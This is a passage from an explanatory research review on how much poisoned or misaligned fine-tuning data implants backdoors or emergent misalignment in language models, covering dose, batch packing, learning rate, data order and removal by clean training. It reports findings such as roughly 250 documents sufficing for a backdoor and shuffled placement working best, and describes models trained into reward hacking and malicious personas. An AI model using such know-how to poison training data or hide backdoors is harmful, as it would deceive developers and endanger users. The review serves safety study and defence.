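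Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question the honesty measure, MASK, because it tests for deception through role-play, which blurs the line between deceiving someone and following instructions. A model that has become more willing to play along with a scenario might then look less honest. So the 1% to 5% result is good reason to doubt that broad changes always need tens of per cent of bad data, but it is weaker evidence about malice or a general change of character.

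### Misalignment after harmless training

Low doses are also hard to study because fine-tuning on harmless data can produce misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 conversations expressing unpopular tastes in subjects such as art, music and architecture. In a separate run, they used 200 correct, practical answers about manure, stool samples and similar subjects. They then sampled 150 answers to each of eight standard questions and graded them with GPT-4o mini.

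After training on the unpopular tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned. After training on the second dataset, 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) were. Gupta and colleagues compare these results with the 4.01% other researchers reported after training on deliberately misaligned code. If a mixture with 5% bad advice produced a 5% misalignment rate, the bad advice might therefore not be the cause. The rate for unpopular tastes also ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending only on the grader and cut-off.

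Some of these answers may come from a model that has partly broken down. Of the 1,200 answers drawn after training on unpopular tastes, 282 (nearly a quarter) failed the coherence test. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written datasets, misalignment and incoherence rose together across the datasets. A model trained on harmless Python functions gave 2% misaligned and 8% incoherent answers. When they kept only models below a limit on incoherence, misalignment was under 1%. The toxic persona feature was also not very active in these models, and Wang and colleagues think the effect is probably distinct from emergent misalignment.

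A model may also give some misaligned answers before any fine-tuning. A version of GPT-4o without safety training scored 7% on Wang and colleagues' test before they fine-tuned it. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that an untrained model gave 5.0% misaligned answers under an unusual prompt. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, models trained with 20% and 27% poisoned data gave 4.5% and 3.7%. Without the untrained model's range for comparison, these rates would look like an effect of the poisoned data.

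Harmless fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Domingues and colleagues built controls for 12 of their 13 misalignment datasets by keeping the prompts and replacing the misaligned answers with aligned ones. They fine-tuned models on both versions with the same settings and seed, and the models trained on the controls showed almost no misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw no misalignment after fine-tuning on correct advice or secure code, so fine-tuning itself is unlikely to explain their 25% and 75% results.

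The contrast with Gupta and colleagues suggests that the oddness of the data matters, although the models and training settings also differed. Training on correct answers to the same prompts tests whether the bad answers made the difference, but not whether any sufficiently strange answers would have had the same effect. A low-dose experiment would ideally control for both possibilities, with equal numbers of examples and training steps. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* has neither control at the end of its scale, because the point plotted as 100% correct is the original GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Small differences between that point and the mixtures could come from fine-tuning itself.

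The baseline also determines how many answers a researcher has to collect. Suppose 5% bad data raises the misalignment rate by two percentage points. If the baseline is zero, 150 independent answers have about a 95% chance of including at least one misaligned answer. If the matched control already gives 5% misaligned answers, the researcher needs around 2,200 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 7% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated answers to the same eight questions are not fully independent, so the real requirement would be higher.

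### Shares that are also counts

The mixtures with 6,000 examples can be described just as well by counts.

| Bad share | Bad examples | Clean examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 5,700 | Toxic persona feature rises, misalignment still 0% (Wang and colleagues) |
| 25% | 1,500 | 4,500 | Misaligned answers after incorrect health advice (Wang and colleagues) |
| 75% | 4,500 | 1,500 | Mild misalignment after insecure code (Wang and colleagues) |
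| 90% | 5,400 | 600 | First tested share above 75%, where misalignment becomes noticeable outside code (*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*) |

The health result of Wang and colleagues is compatible with three rules. Misalignment could appear when bad examples reach a 25% share, when they number 1,500, or when there are only 4,500 correct examples to prevent it. In a dataset of 60,000, the first rule would require 15,000 bad examples, the second 1,500 and the third 55,500. Both research teams used the same total, so combining their results does not show which rule is correct.

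The toxic persona feature rises at 300 examples and 250 documents were enough for a backdoor, but the similarity between these numbers is not evidence of a common threshold. The 300 examples were short fine-tuning conversations that raised an internal feature without producing misaligned answers, whereas the 250 documents were long pretraining texts that produced a visible backdoor. Both numbers also depend on which doses the researchers tried. For example, if Wang and colleagues had used 60,000 examples in total, their 5% mixture would have contained 3,000 bad ones.

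*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) includes a comparison in which the total number of training examples varies. The researchers trained some models only on misaligned data about finance, medicine or sports, and others on misaligned data plus unrelated chat conversations. Adding the conversations slightly reduced misalignment for some topics but did not eliminate it, and the choice of topic had a much larger effect. This is consistent with a count threshold, because the added conversations leave the number of bad examples unchanged, but also with a share threshold if the bad share stayed above it after mixing.

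## How many distinct examples a broad trait shift needs

When researchers fine-tune a model only on bad examples, the proportional dose is always 100%. Any difference in effect between a large dataset and a small one must then come from the number of distinct examples, training steps, or repetitions of each example.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who discovered emergent misalignment, compared datasets of different sizes. Their main dataset has 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives their results for the full set as 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

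### Equal training on fewer examples

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on subsets of 2,000 and 500 examples. They trained for one pass through the full set, three through the 2,000 examples and twelve through the 500, to keep the number of training steps the same. Models trained on fewer distinct examples were less misaligned, and the researchers concluded that 500 were not enough.

With equal steps and no clean data in any run, neither short training nor dilution can explain the difference.

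Twelve passes could still have an effect of their own, because a model can fit 500 answers by memorising them, which may change its other answers less than learning a general habit would. In the *Peer Review File* of the *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues state that training for multiple epochs does not increase emergent misalignment. Repetition therefore cannot replace new examples in their setting, but it remains unclear whether the 500-example models were limited by a lack of variety or by the repetition itself.

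An exchange in the same file shows that "distinct" can be hard to define. Betley and colleagues had also induced misalignment with lists of numbers that have sinister associations, and a referee suspected that the lists were repetitive because few such numbers exist. The researchers replied that they had filtered out repeated prompts and that each prompt contains its own starting sequence, which affects the answer. The examples are therefore different texts that draw on a small stock of sinister numbers, so counting distinct texts can overstate a dataset's variety.

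### Smaller datasets that were enough

Taylor and colleagues (2025) produced broad misalignment in GPT-4.1 with School of Reward Hacks, a dataset whose answers exploit weaknesses in the grading instead of doing the task well. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), it has 1,073 tasks, about a sixth as many as the insecure-code set. The tasks are of 35 types, and only 100 involve coding, so this smaller dataset may well be more varied than the insecure-code set.

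*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a later paper by Betley and others, describes an even smaller dataset of 90 facts that match Hitler's biography but are each harmless alone. Models fine-tuned on them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. A model may need relatively few of these facts to settle on that persona because they all point to one famous person. Insecure code is more ambiguous, since a careless programmer could have written it as easily as a malicious one.

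These datasets differ from insecure code in too many ways to show how the effect depends on the number of examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* is a better comparison because it draws subsets of different sizes from a single dataset. Its main experiments fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice for one epoch in batches of 16. This raised the share of misaligned answers to a standard set of 44 questions from less than 5% to about 45%.

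Training on a random 5% of the examples, or 295, produced about the same rate of misalignment as the full dataset, if anything slightly higher. Training on only 1%, or 59, produced little misalignment, but a single pass through 59 examples takes just four steps. In these experiments, the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, took ten steps to reach its maximum. If the smallest subsets used the same schedule, the model had hardly begun to train when the pass ended.

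They also ran a version with equal steps, in which the model made about 100 passes through 59 examples chosen by their estimated contribution to misalignment. Training on the top 59 produced most of the misalignment of the full dataset, while training on the bottom 59 barely raised the misalignment rate.

| Training data (no clean examples) | Distinct examples | Passes | Model | Broad misalignment |
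|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 6,000 | 1 | GPT-4o | 20% on selected questions, 6% on registered ones |
| Insecure code, subset | 500 | 12 | GPT-4o | Lower; "not enough" in the researchers' view |
| Bad career advice | 5,900 | 1 | OLMo 3 7B | About 45% |
| Bad career advice, random subset | 295 | 1 | OLMo 3 7B | About 45% or slightly more |
| Bad career advice, most influential | 59 | About 100 | OLMo 3 7B | Most of the full-set rate |
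| Bad career advice, least influential | 59 | About 100 | OLMo 3 7B | Barely raised |

A broad shift still appeared after 100 passes through the top 59 examples, so heavy repetition does not by itself prevent one. Lack of variety is therefore the likelier reason that 500 pieces of insecure code had a weak effect, although that experiment used a different model and a different kind of data.

It is less clear why 295 pieces of career advice were enough when 500 pieces of code were not. The two experiments used different models, graders and training methods. The test questions may also have made the advice look more effective. Sixteen of the 44 are requests for help with a risky situation, such as a pan of burning oil or a swallowed battery. The fine-tuned models were more likely to give misaligned answers to these, and the researchers thought this was because these questions were more likely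 to ask for advice. Even for advice, 295 is not a general threshold, since Wang and colleagues found no measurable misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 bad examples mixed with 5,700 correct ones.

### What makes an example count for more

The format of the training data can greatly affect the misalignment rate, and a count of bad examples doesn't reflect this. In the code version of the medical data from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, a patient's question becomes a function to complete, and the bad advice becomes the function's output. Across the models and datasets tested, the code format lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

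Code is not always the weaker format, though. The *Peer Review File* lists misalignment rates for GPT-4.1 of 48% after training on insecure code, 48% after bad medical advice, 40% after bad legal advice and 51% after bad security advice. Qwen3-32B, an open model, reached only 18%, 5% and 14% on the three advice datasets. With the legal data, GPT-4.1's rate was eight times Qwen3-32B's, a much larger difference than the average effect of changing the format.

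Harmful text may contribute little to a broad trait shift unless it is in the form of an answer. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched four open models for features similar to the toxic persona feature. Among a million web documents, they found that those activating these features most strongly were stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning clearly changed behaviour when a language model had turned the same content into pairs of instructions and responses.

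The conversion changed both the structure and the wording, and Vetter and colleagues don't claim to know which change matters. The finding still limits comparisons between fine-tuning examples and poisoned web pages, because a document about a villain and an answer in a villain's voice may have very different effects. In their standard fine-tuning runs, misalignment rates also varied with the number of examples held constant, from 16.7% to 35.0% across models and topics. Each run used a dataset of 5,400 subtly harmful answers, one epoch and the same eight test questions.

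*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the shifts "highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data" and recommends controlling for confounders such as response length. If longer answers have more effect, a comparison between 500 long answers and 2,000 short ones could understate the effect of adding examples.

### Distance between training and test

How far a trait appears to have spread also depends on where researchers test for it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated similarity of topic from similarity of task, which most experiments mix together. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), and wrote 4,100 training prompts for each of the twelve combinations. They fine-tuned a model on misaligned answers from one combination,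 then tested it on all twelve.

Misalignment spread easily from one topic to another but less easily from one task to another. Models trained on bad tutoring were considerably more misaligned on tutoring prompts than models trained on bad critiques, whatever the topic. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling someone what to do. A test made up of advice requests will therefore show a lower threshold for bad advice than for bad critiques, even when both datasets contain 4,100 examples.

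Askin and colleagues also point out that some prompts leave little room for a misaligned answer. A model can give plausible but ruinous advice to someone who asks what to do with their savings, but it is much harder to write a coherent and malicious summary of a passage about mathematics. A language model rated prompts by how much room they left for a misaligned answer, without seeing any answers. After fine-tuning, misaligned answers tended to be more common on the prompts it rated higher.

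*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* measures how similar 822 test prompts are to the training data. The researchers ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged the activations from a middle layer to find the centre of the training data. They calculated each test prompt's distance from this centre as 1 minus the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score the malice of its answers.

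Prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering) over twelve combinations of model and dataset. For models without the harmful fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the pattern does not come from the prompts alone. These figures overstate how well distance predicts malice for a single prompt, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. Still, the relationship appeared in all twelve cases and over many layers.

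A number of examples that seems too small when a model is tested on questions unlike its training data could be large enough when the questions are similar to that data. Training on 500 pieces of insecure code was not enough to cause a broad shift in general conversation, but the same models might have behaved worse on prompts that resembled their training data. *Conditional misalignment* documents models with this pattern.

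### Estimating each example's contribution

Examples also differ in their effect within a single dataset, where topic and format are nearly constant. Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* applied them to the career advice in the following steps.

1. Fine-tune a model on the full dataset, have it answer each test question ten times, and grade the answers.
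2. Compute the change in the weights that would make the misaligned answers more probable and the aligned ones less probable.
3. Compute the change in the weights that training on each individual example would cause.
4. Give an example a high score if these two changes point in the same direction.
5. Remove or keep the examples with the highest or lowest scores, train new models on what remains, and measure their misalignment rates.

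The score comes from influence functions, a method from statistics:

influence of example z = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here φ measures the behaviour, ℓ(z) is the model's loss on example z, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. H describes the curvature of the loss, and so how freely the weights can move in each direction. For a large model, H is too big to compute exactly, so the researchers used an approximation. A simpler score that leaves out H worked nearly as well.

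The formula is valid only for small changes near a minimum of the loss, and removing a fifth of the data is a large change. The real test is therefore to train new models, which the researchers did twelve times for each selection, with different random seeds and data orders.

Removing a random 20% of the career advice left the misalignment rate at about 45%. Removing the most influential 20% instead lowered the rate by about 5 points, and removing the least influential 20% raised it by almost 10. Removing the 20% rated most harmful by WildGuard, a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless, had no significant effect. So the examples that a safety filter rates most harmful are not necessarily the ones that contribute most to misalignment.

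The differences are larger when models train only on the selected examples. The researchers sorted the data by influence and divided it into ten equal parts of 590 examples. Compared with models trained on a random tenth of the data, models trained on the most influential part had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher, and models trained on the least influential part had a rate about 20 points lower. The rate mostly fell as influence decreased, which suggests that influence varies continuously across the examples, rather than a few being potent and the rest equivalent.

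Part of this difference comes from how well the examples teach the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential 20% of examples gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for one trained on the full dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a similar link in a model trained on risky financial advice, whose misalignment mostly rose as its training loss fell.

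In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) scored training examples by their effect on a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil", instead of their effect on particular answers. They tested this on datasets that were half misaligned and half benign. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make models substantially more "evil" than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, models trained on the full mixture had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and those trained on the selected subset scored roughly ten times as high.

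This is weaker evidence than it looks that some bad examples have more effect than others. When half the dataset is benign, a good ranking puts mostly bad examples at the top, so selecting the top 20% also removes most of the benign data. The higher score may come from the larger share of bad examples as well as from their individual effects. The career-advice experiments avoid this problem because every example in them is bad.

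Kowal and colleagues also applied their methods to OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that one of the simpler methods ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. Some of this improvement could come from training on less data, but the result suggests that unequal influence also occurs outside artificial datasets.

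What makes an example influential is still uncertain. In the career-advice data, a language model rated examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety, overconfidence and potential for harm. Influential examples were more often overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate, and choosing training data by these ratings had less effect than choosing it by influence. An example's length and the model's loss on it did not predict influence well either.

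The link with clear wrongness seems to conflict with a result from Wang and colleagues. They compared whole datasets of 6,000 obviously wrong and 6,000 subtly wrong answers, and found that the subtle ones caused slightly more misalignment. But the difference was small, and a dataset of subtle errors can still contain some that are clearer than others. Neither result supports a simple rule for weighting examples by how obvious their errors are.

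### What an effective count would mean

If examples are unequal, they can be converted to a common unit. Let R(n) be the misalignment rate after training on n random examples from a reference dataset, with the number of training steps held fixed. The effective count of any other training set is the n for which R(n) equals the rate that set produces. If 3,000 pieces of insecure code had the same effect as 500 random pieces of career advice, their effective count would be 500, and each piece of code would count as a sixth of a piece of advice.

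The career-advice results show how limited an effective count would be. The misalignment rate hardly changed between 295 and 5,900 random examples, so a dataset that produced a rate of about 45% could have an effective count anywhere in that range. The most influential 5% of examples produced a rate of up to 60%, and no number of random examples came close to that. An effective count makes sense only where the effect is still rising with the number of examples, which seems to be below about 300 for this model and dataset.

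How much an example contributes also depends on what else is in the training set, so the effect of a dataset can't be calculated by adding up a fixed weight for each example. Removing the least influential 20% from the full dataset raised the misalignment rate, which would give those examples a negative weight. But models trained only on the least influential 5% gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, well above the rate before fine-tuning, so on their own these examples have a positive weight.

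How much influence each example has also depends on the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* compared the influence scores that different models assigned to the same examples. For automotive advice, most rank correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice, some were negative. The scores are noisy, but those from two runs of the same model with different seeds still had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores generally had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own.

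A threshold such as "more than 500 examples" is therefore specific to one combination of dataset, model and test questions. To learn whether it holds for another dataset, researchers would have to train on random subsets of that dataset, drawing several subsets of each size and keeping the number of training steps constant.

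## Training steps, order and later clean training

A count of bad examples doesn't show how they are used in training. A training run can spread 500 bad examples over 500 updates or pack them into five, use a high or low learning rate, and place the examples at the start or the end. If the dose is how far training pushes the weights towards the bad behaviour, these choices should change how many examples a model needs to learn it.

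The simplest version of this idea adds up the pushes. Let kₜ be the number of bad examples in the batch at training step t, B the batch size and ηₜ the learning rate. Then

total push = Σ ηₜ × kₜ / B

With a constant learning rate and batch size this equals η × b / B, so the number of bad examples would measure the dose exactly, as long as nobody changed the training recipe. The formula also makes two incorrect predictions. It implies that packing the same bad examples into fewer batches makes no difference, and that a learning rate 16 times as high cuts the required number of bad examples to a sixteenth.

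### Packing bad examples into fewer batches

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B to switch to German, varying both the share of bad examples in each poisoned batch and how often those batches came. Bad examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of a poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given share, the success rate depended on the number of bad examples used so far, regardless of how many clean batches came in between. When the share was higher, the model needed more bad examples but slightly fewer training steps.

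When the share of bad examples in each poisoned batch rose from 10% to 50%, the model needed slightly fewer poisoned steps. If only the total number of bad examples mattered, it would have needed a fifth as many. Souly and colleagues therefore suggest that the model needs a certain number of sequential updates on bad data. These updates can have clean training between them, since putting four clean batches between the poisoned ones did not raise the requirement.

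The number of updates needed isn't constant either. When every example in the batch was bad, the same model learned the backdoor in about four steps, which took about 4,100 examples. Putting more bad examples in each batch therefore reduces the number of steps needed, but less than proportionally. This may be because the optimisers commonly used for language models rescale each update according to the size of recent ones, so five times as many bad examples in a batch don't move the weights five times as far.

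The distinction between the number of poisoned examples and the number of updates on them hardly matters for a realistic attack. A few hundred documents scattered through a pretraining corpus will rarely share a batch, so nearly every one is in a separate update. The German experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo used a batch size of 1, so the number of bad examples equals the number of updates on them. Much of the evidence for a constant number of examples is therefore equally good evidence for a constant number of updates.

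The Llama runs used batches of 32, so the number of updates containing a bad example varied somewhat even when the number of bad examples was fixed. Thirty bad examples mixed with 30 refusals and 1,000 harmless instructions land in about 20 different batches, compared with nearly 30 when there are 100,000 harmless instructions. If only the number of these updates mattered, the backdoor should have been somewhat easier to learn in the larger dataset, and there is no sign that it was. But the expected difference is small, and mild dilution by the extra clean data could have cancelled it.

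### The learning rate changes the count

OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets users multiply the default learning rate. Souly and colleagues tried multipliers from 1 to 16 on GPT-3.5-turbo. They used 1,000 examples in total each time and increased the number of bad examples in steps of ten. The number of bad examples needed for a success rate above 80% fell from 90 at the lowest multiplier to 20 at the highest.

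The adding-up formula predicts that the number of bad examples needed falls from 90 to about 6. The grid was coarse, so the true ratio could differ somewhat from 4.5, but if 6 were enough, training with ten bad examples would have succeeded. As with dense batches, a stronger push at each step helped less than proportionally.

The number of bad examples needed is constant only for a fixed training recipe. When the dataset grew a hundredfold, the number needed to poison GPT-3.5-turbo stayed between 50 and 90. Changing the learning rate moved that number across a wider range, even with no clean examples added. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed more bad examples at lower learning rates. A figure such as 250 documents therefore depends on the learning rate, and 250 might be too few for a developer who uses a lower one.

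Souly and colleagues tested three Pythia checkpoints from different points in pretraining, and all three needed roughly the same number of fully poisoned batches. This held whether they used one low learning rate for all three or the rate each checkpoint had in the original training run, though the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results at its original rate. Each batch contained over a thousand poisoned examples, so the test may be too crude to detect a difference of a few dozen examples.

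### Broad misalignment during a training run

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on how training length affects broad traits. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, they argue that emergent misalignment results from continuing to train a model after it has learned its task. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They also trained a copy of each model on secure code, to measure how much any fine-tuning on code would change it. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 128, which takes 43 steps.

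In the test, each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. Another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this condition with both random seeds, and three more met it with one seed.

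This gave seven misaligned runs to examine. Schreiber and Goldstein had saved each model every few steps, so they could look for the latest point at which it was not yet significantly worse than its twin. By then the models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average. Stopping at that point would have kept more than 90% of the task performance in five of the seven runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

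| Last step without significant misalignment | Bad examples trained on by then (128 per step) | Share of task learned by then | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% | DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 100% | DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 |
| 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% | Qwen3-235B, seed 200 |
| 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% | Qwen3-235B, seed 100 |
| 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% | Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 100% | Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 |
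| 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 |

There is fairly convincing evidence that the models learn most of the task before the broad shift appears. Calling them "overtrained" is more doubtful, because the word suggests too many passes over the same material, and these models never trained on the same example twice. DeepSeek-V3.1 had trained on 1,024 distinct pieces of insecure code at step 8 and on all 5,400 by the end, so stopping early reduces the number of distinct bad examples as well as the number of steps. The earlier finding that GPT-4o became less misaligned when trained on 500 pieces of insecure code than on 6,000, with equal training steps, suggests that training on fewer distinct examples could account for part of the benefit of stopping early.

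The search for a safe stopping point is also biased towards late checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the end of training and took the first checkpoint where the difference was not significant, so a chance dip late in the run would count as safe. A model with no significant difference may still have changed. When they gave the early-stopped Qwen3-235B system prompts that invited malicious or insecure behaviour, 43% to 48% of its completions were misaligned, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the secure-code version. Early stopping seems to have mostly hidden the problem in that model. It reduced misalignment more in DeepSeek-V3.1, where a prompt to be evil led to misaligned completions 45% of the time in the early-stopped version and 74% in the fully trained one.

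In a separate run on GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein kept the data the same, including the number, share and variety of bad examples, but lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. They did this because OpenAI's service doesn't give users intermediate checkpoints. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while the alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank by about three quarters, from 2.38 points to 0.56. They tried only one reduced rate, so how the gap varies with the learning rate is unknown, but the result shows that a broad trait shift can depend on the training settings as much as a backdoor does.

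### Model size and the choice of data

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models tended to become more misaligned. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, size correlated with the alignment gap at r = 0.67 (p = 0.012), so it accounts for about 45% of the variation. They caution that the two largest effects, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could be driving the correlation. The size used for GPT-4o is also an outside estimate.

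They suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, but it can apply only to insecure code. When they fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned, including the smallest, which has 4 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues likewise cite Turner and colleagues (2025), in whose work a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

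Misalignment began earlier in training on medical advice than on code. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 4 or earlier, and one model was already misaligned at the first checkpoint. If the batches were the same size as for code, the models had seen at most 512 examples by step 4. They had made on average 38.6% of their eventual progress by then, so no stopping point avoided significant misalignment while keeping 90% of that progress. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the 93% for code, because it measures the fall in training loss, whereas the code figure comes from a test of how often the model writes insecure code. But the different measures are unlikely to explain the gap between 4 steps for medical advice and 8 to 36 for code.

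Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to similar content, since reckless advice to patients overlaps with test items about harm and safety. The truthfulness results fit this explanation, because the truthfulness test has less in common with medical advice than the alignment test does, and truthfulness mostly declined late in the medical runs, if at all. So how many steps it takes for a trait to change depends on the trait, even within one training run.

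### Sudden changes and reinforcement learning

If broad misalignment appears suddenly during training, a small difference in dose could determine whether a run ends before or after the change. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported such a change using the most minimal form of LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), models of several families and sizes learned the internal directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The same paper cites Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that the answers turned bad well after the gradient norm, and with it the size of the updates, had peaked.

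*An Emergent Mirage* describes an attempt to reproduce the sudden change in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on risky financial advice. The researchers measured how sharply the add-on's weights changed direction at each point in training. The weights turned at around step 200, but misaligned answers didn't increase at the same time, and the turn did not recur when the researchers misaligned the model again later. This casts doubt on the turn as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that misalignment builds up smoothly, because the behavioural measurements also contain large jumps.

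Misalignment also grows during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that a grader scores highly. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded incorrect answers. The models became more misaligned as training went on, but also less coherent, so Wang and colleagues reported the latest checkpoint that stayed below a limit on incoherence. Such a run has no fixed dose, because the model keeps producing new bad answers for the grader to reward.

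None of these training curves can separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more bad examples. That requires varying the amount of training while keeping the data the same, and the few experiments that do this disagree. Tripling the number of passes through the data barely changed the misalignment of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under ordinary fine-tuning. But for OLMo 3 7B, four steps on 59 pieces of career advice caused little misalignment, while many passes through the 59 most influential pieces caused a great deal. Most likely, a model needs some minimum amount of training for the shift to appear, and repeating the data beyond that adds little. The low-learning-rate run on GPT-4o also fits this explanation if its steps, which were 33 times smaller, were enough for the model to learn the task but not enough to produce the broad shift.

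### Bad examples first, last or spread out

Two runs with the same examples, step count and learning rate can still differ in the order of the data. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of order by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, with the bad examples and their matching refusals shuffled among them, all placed at the beginning, or all placed at the end.

Shuffling the bad examples among the harmless ones was the most effective way to implant the backdoor. Putting the bad examples last worked about as well if there were at least 100 of them. Putting them first mostly failed, because training on the harmless instructions that followed gradually removed the backdoor. The pattern was similar with 1,000 and 10,000 total examples.

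Very small doses behaved differently. Twenty bad examples could leave a backdoor if they came first but not if they came last. Souly and colleagues infer that training on harmless examples first made the backdoor harder to learn. This is supported by the finding that, when the bad examples came last, a model needed fewer of them after 1,000 harmless instructions than after 10,000. They say they have no good explanation, but guess that the earlier training moves the weights to a place from which the backdoor is harder to reach.

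Here more clean data raises the number of bad examples needed, which is an exception to the constant count. This also seems to conflict with the Pythia checkpoints, which learned the German switch equally fast regardless of how much clean pretraining they had received. But those checkpoints received thousands of bad examples within a few steps, and a dose that large could easily hide a difference between needing 20 and needing 100.

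The effect of order also depends on the learning rate, which many training runs lower steadily towards zero. When Souly and colleagues did this with Llama, the shuffled runs gave much the same results as before, but bad examples at the end no longer worked because the last updates were so small. With such a schedule, earlier examples change the weights more but are followed by more clean training. Bad examples in the middle of the run may therefore be the most effective, which would help explain why shuffling works so well.

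### Removing the behaviour afterwards

Backdoors vary widely in how long they survive clean training. In Llama, training on 100,000 harmless instructions brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen earlier. That is about 3,100 steps at a batch size of 32, although the paper's caption gives 32,000 steps. In Pythia, further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor that switches the model to German, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

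The way a model acquired a backdoor also affected how quickly the backdoor faded. Souly and colleagues compared three Pythia models trained on different densities and frequencies of poisoned batches. All three switched to German almost every time at the end of the poisoning, but they lost the behaviour at different speeds during clean training. One model's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 clean steps. Souly and colleagues draw no rule from only three cases, but the comparison shows that models with equal success rates at one moment can differ in how firmly they have learned the behaviour.

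Far fewer examples are enough if they correct the behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that had learned the switch from 90 or 180 bad examples among 10,000, and trained them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and with 100 or more its success rate was below 30%, though not zero. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples removed the backdoor almost completely.

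Emergent misalignment can disappear just as quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 samples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code in batches of four. After 35 steps, the misalignment rate was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, a different domain from the insecure code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The paper reports 120 clean samples in its text and 200 in a table, while 35 batches of four make 140. All three figures are a small fraction of the 6,000 insecure samples.

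Comparing these runs with the shuffled ones shows how little the final totals determine. The table uses 140 for the number of secure-code examples.

| Model | Bad examples | Clean examples | Bad share | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4,500 | 1,500 | 75% | Shuffled | Mild misalignment |
| GPT-4o | 6,000 | 140 | 97.7% | Clean examples last | 0.1% misaligned |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90 | 9,910 | 0.90% | Shuffled | Backdoor works on over 80% of prompts |
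| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90 | 10,010 | 0.89% | 100 corrective examples last | Backdoor works on under 30% of prompts |

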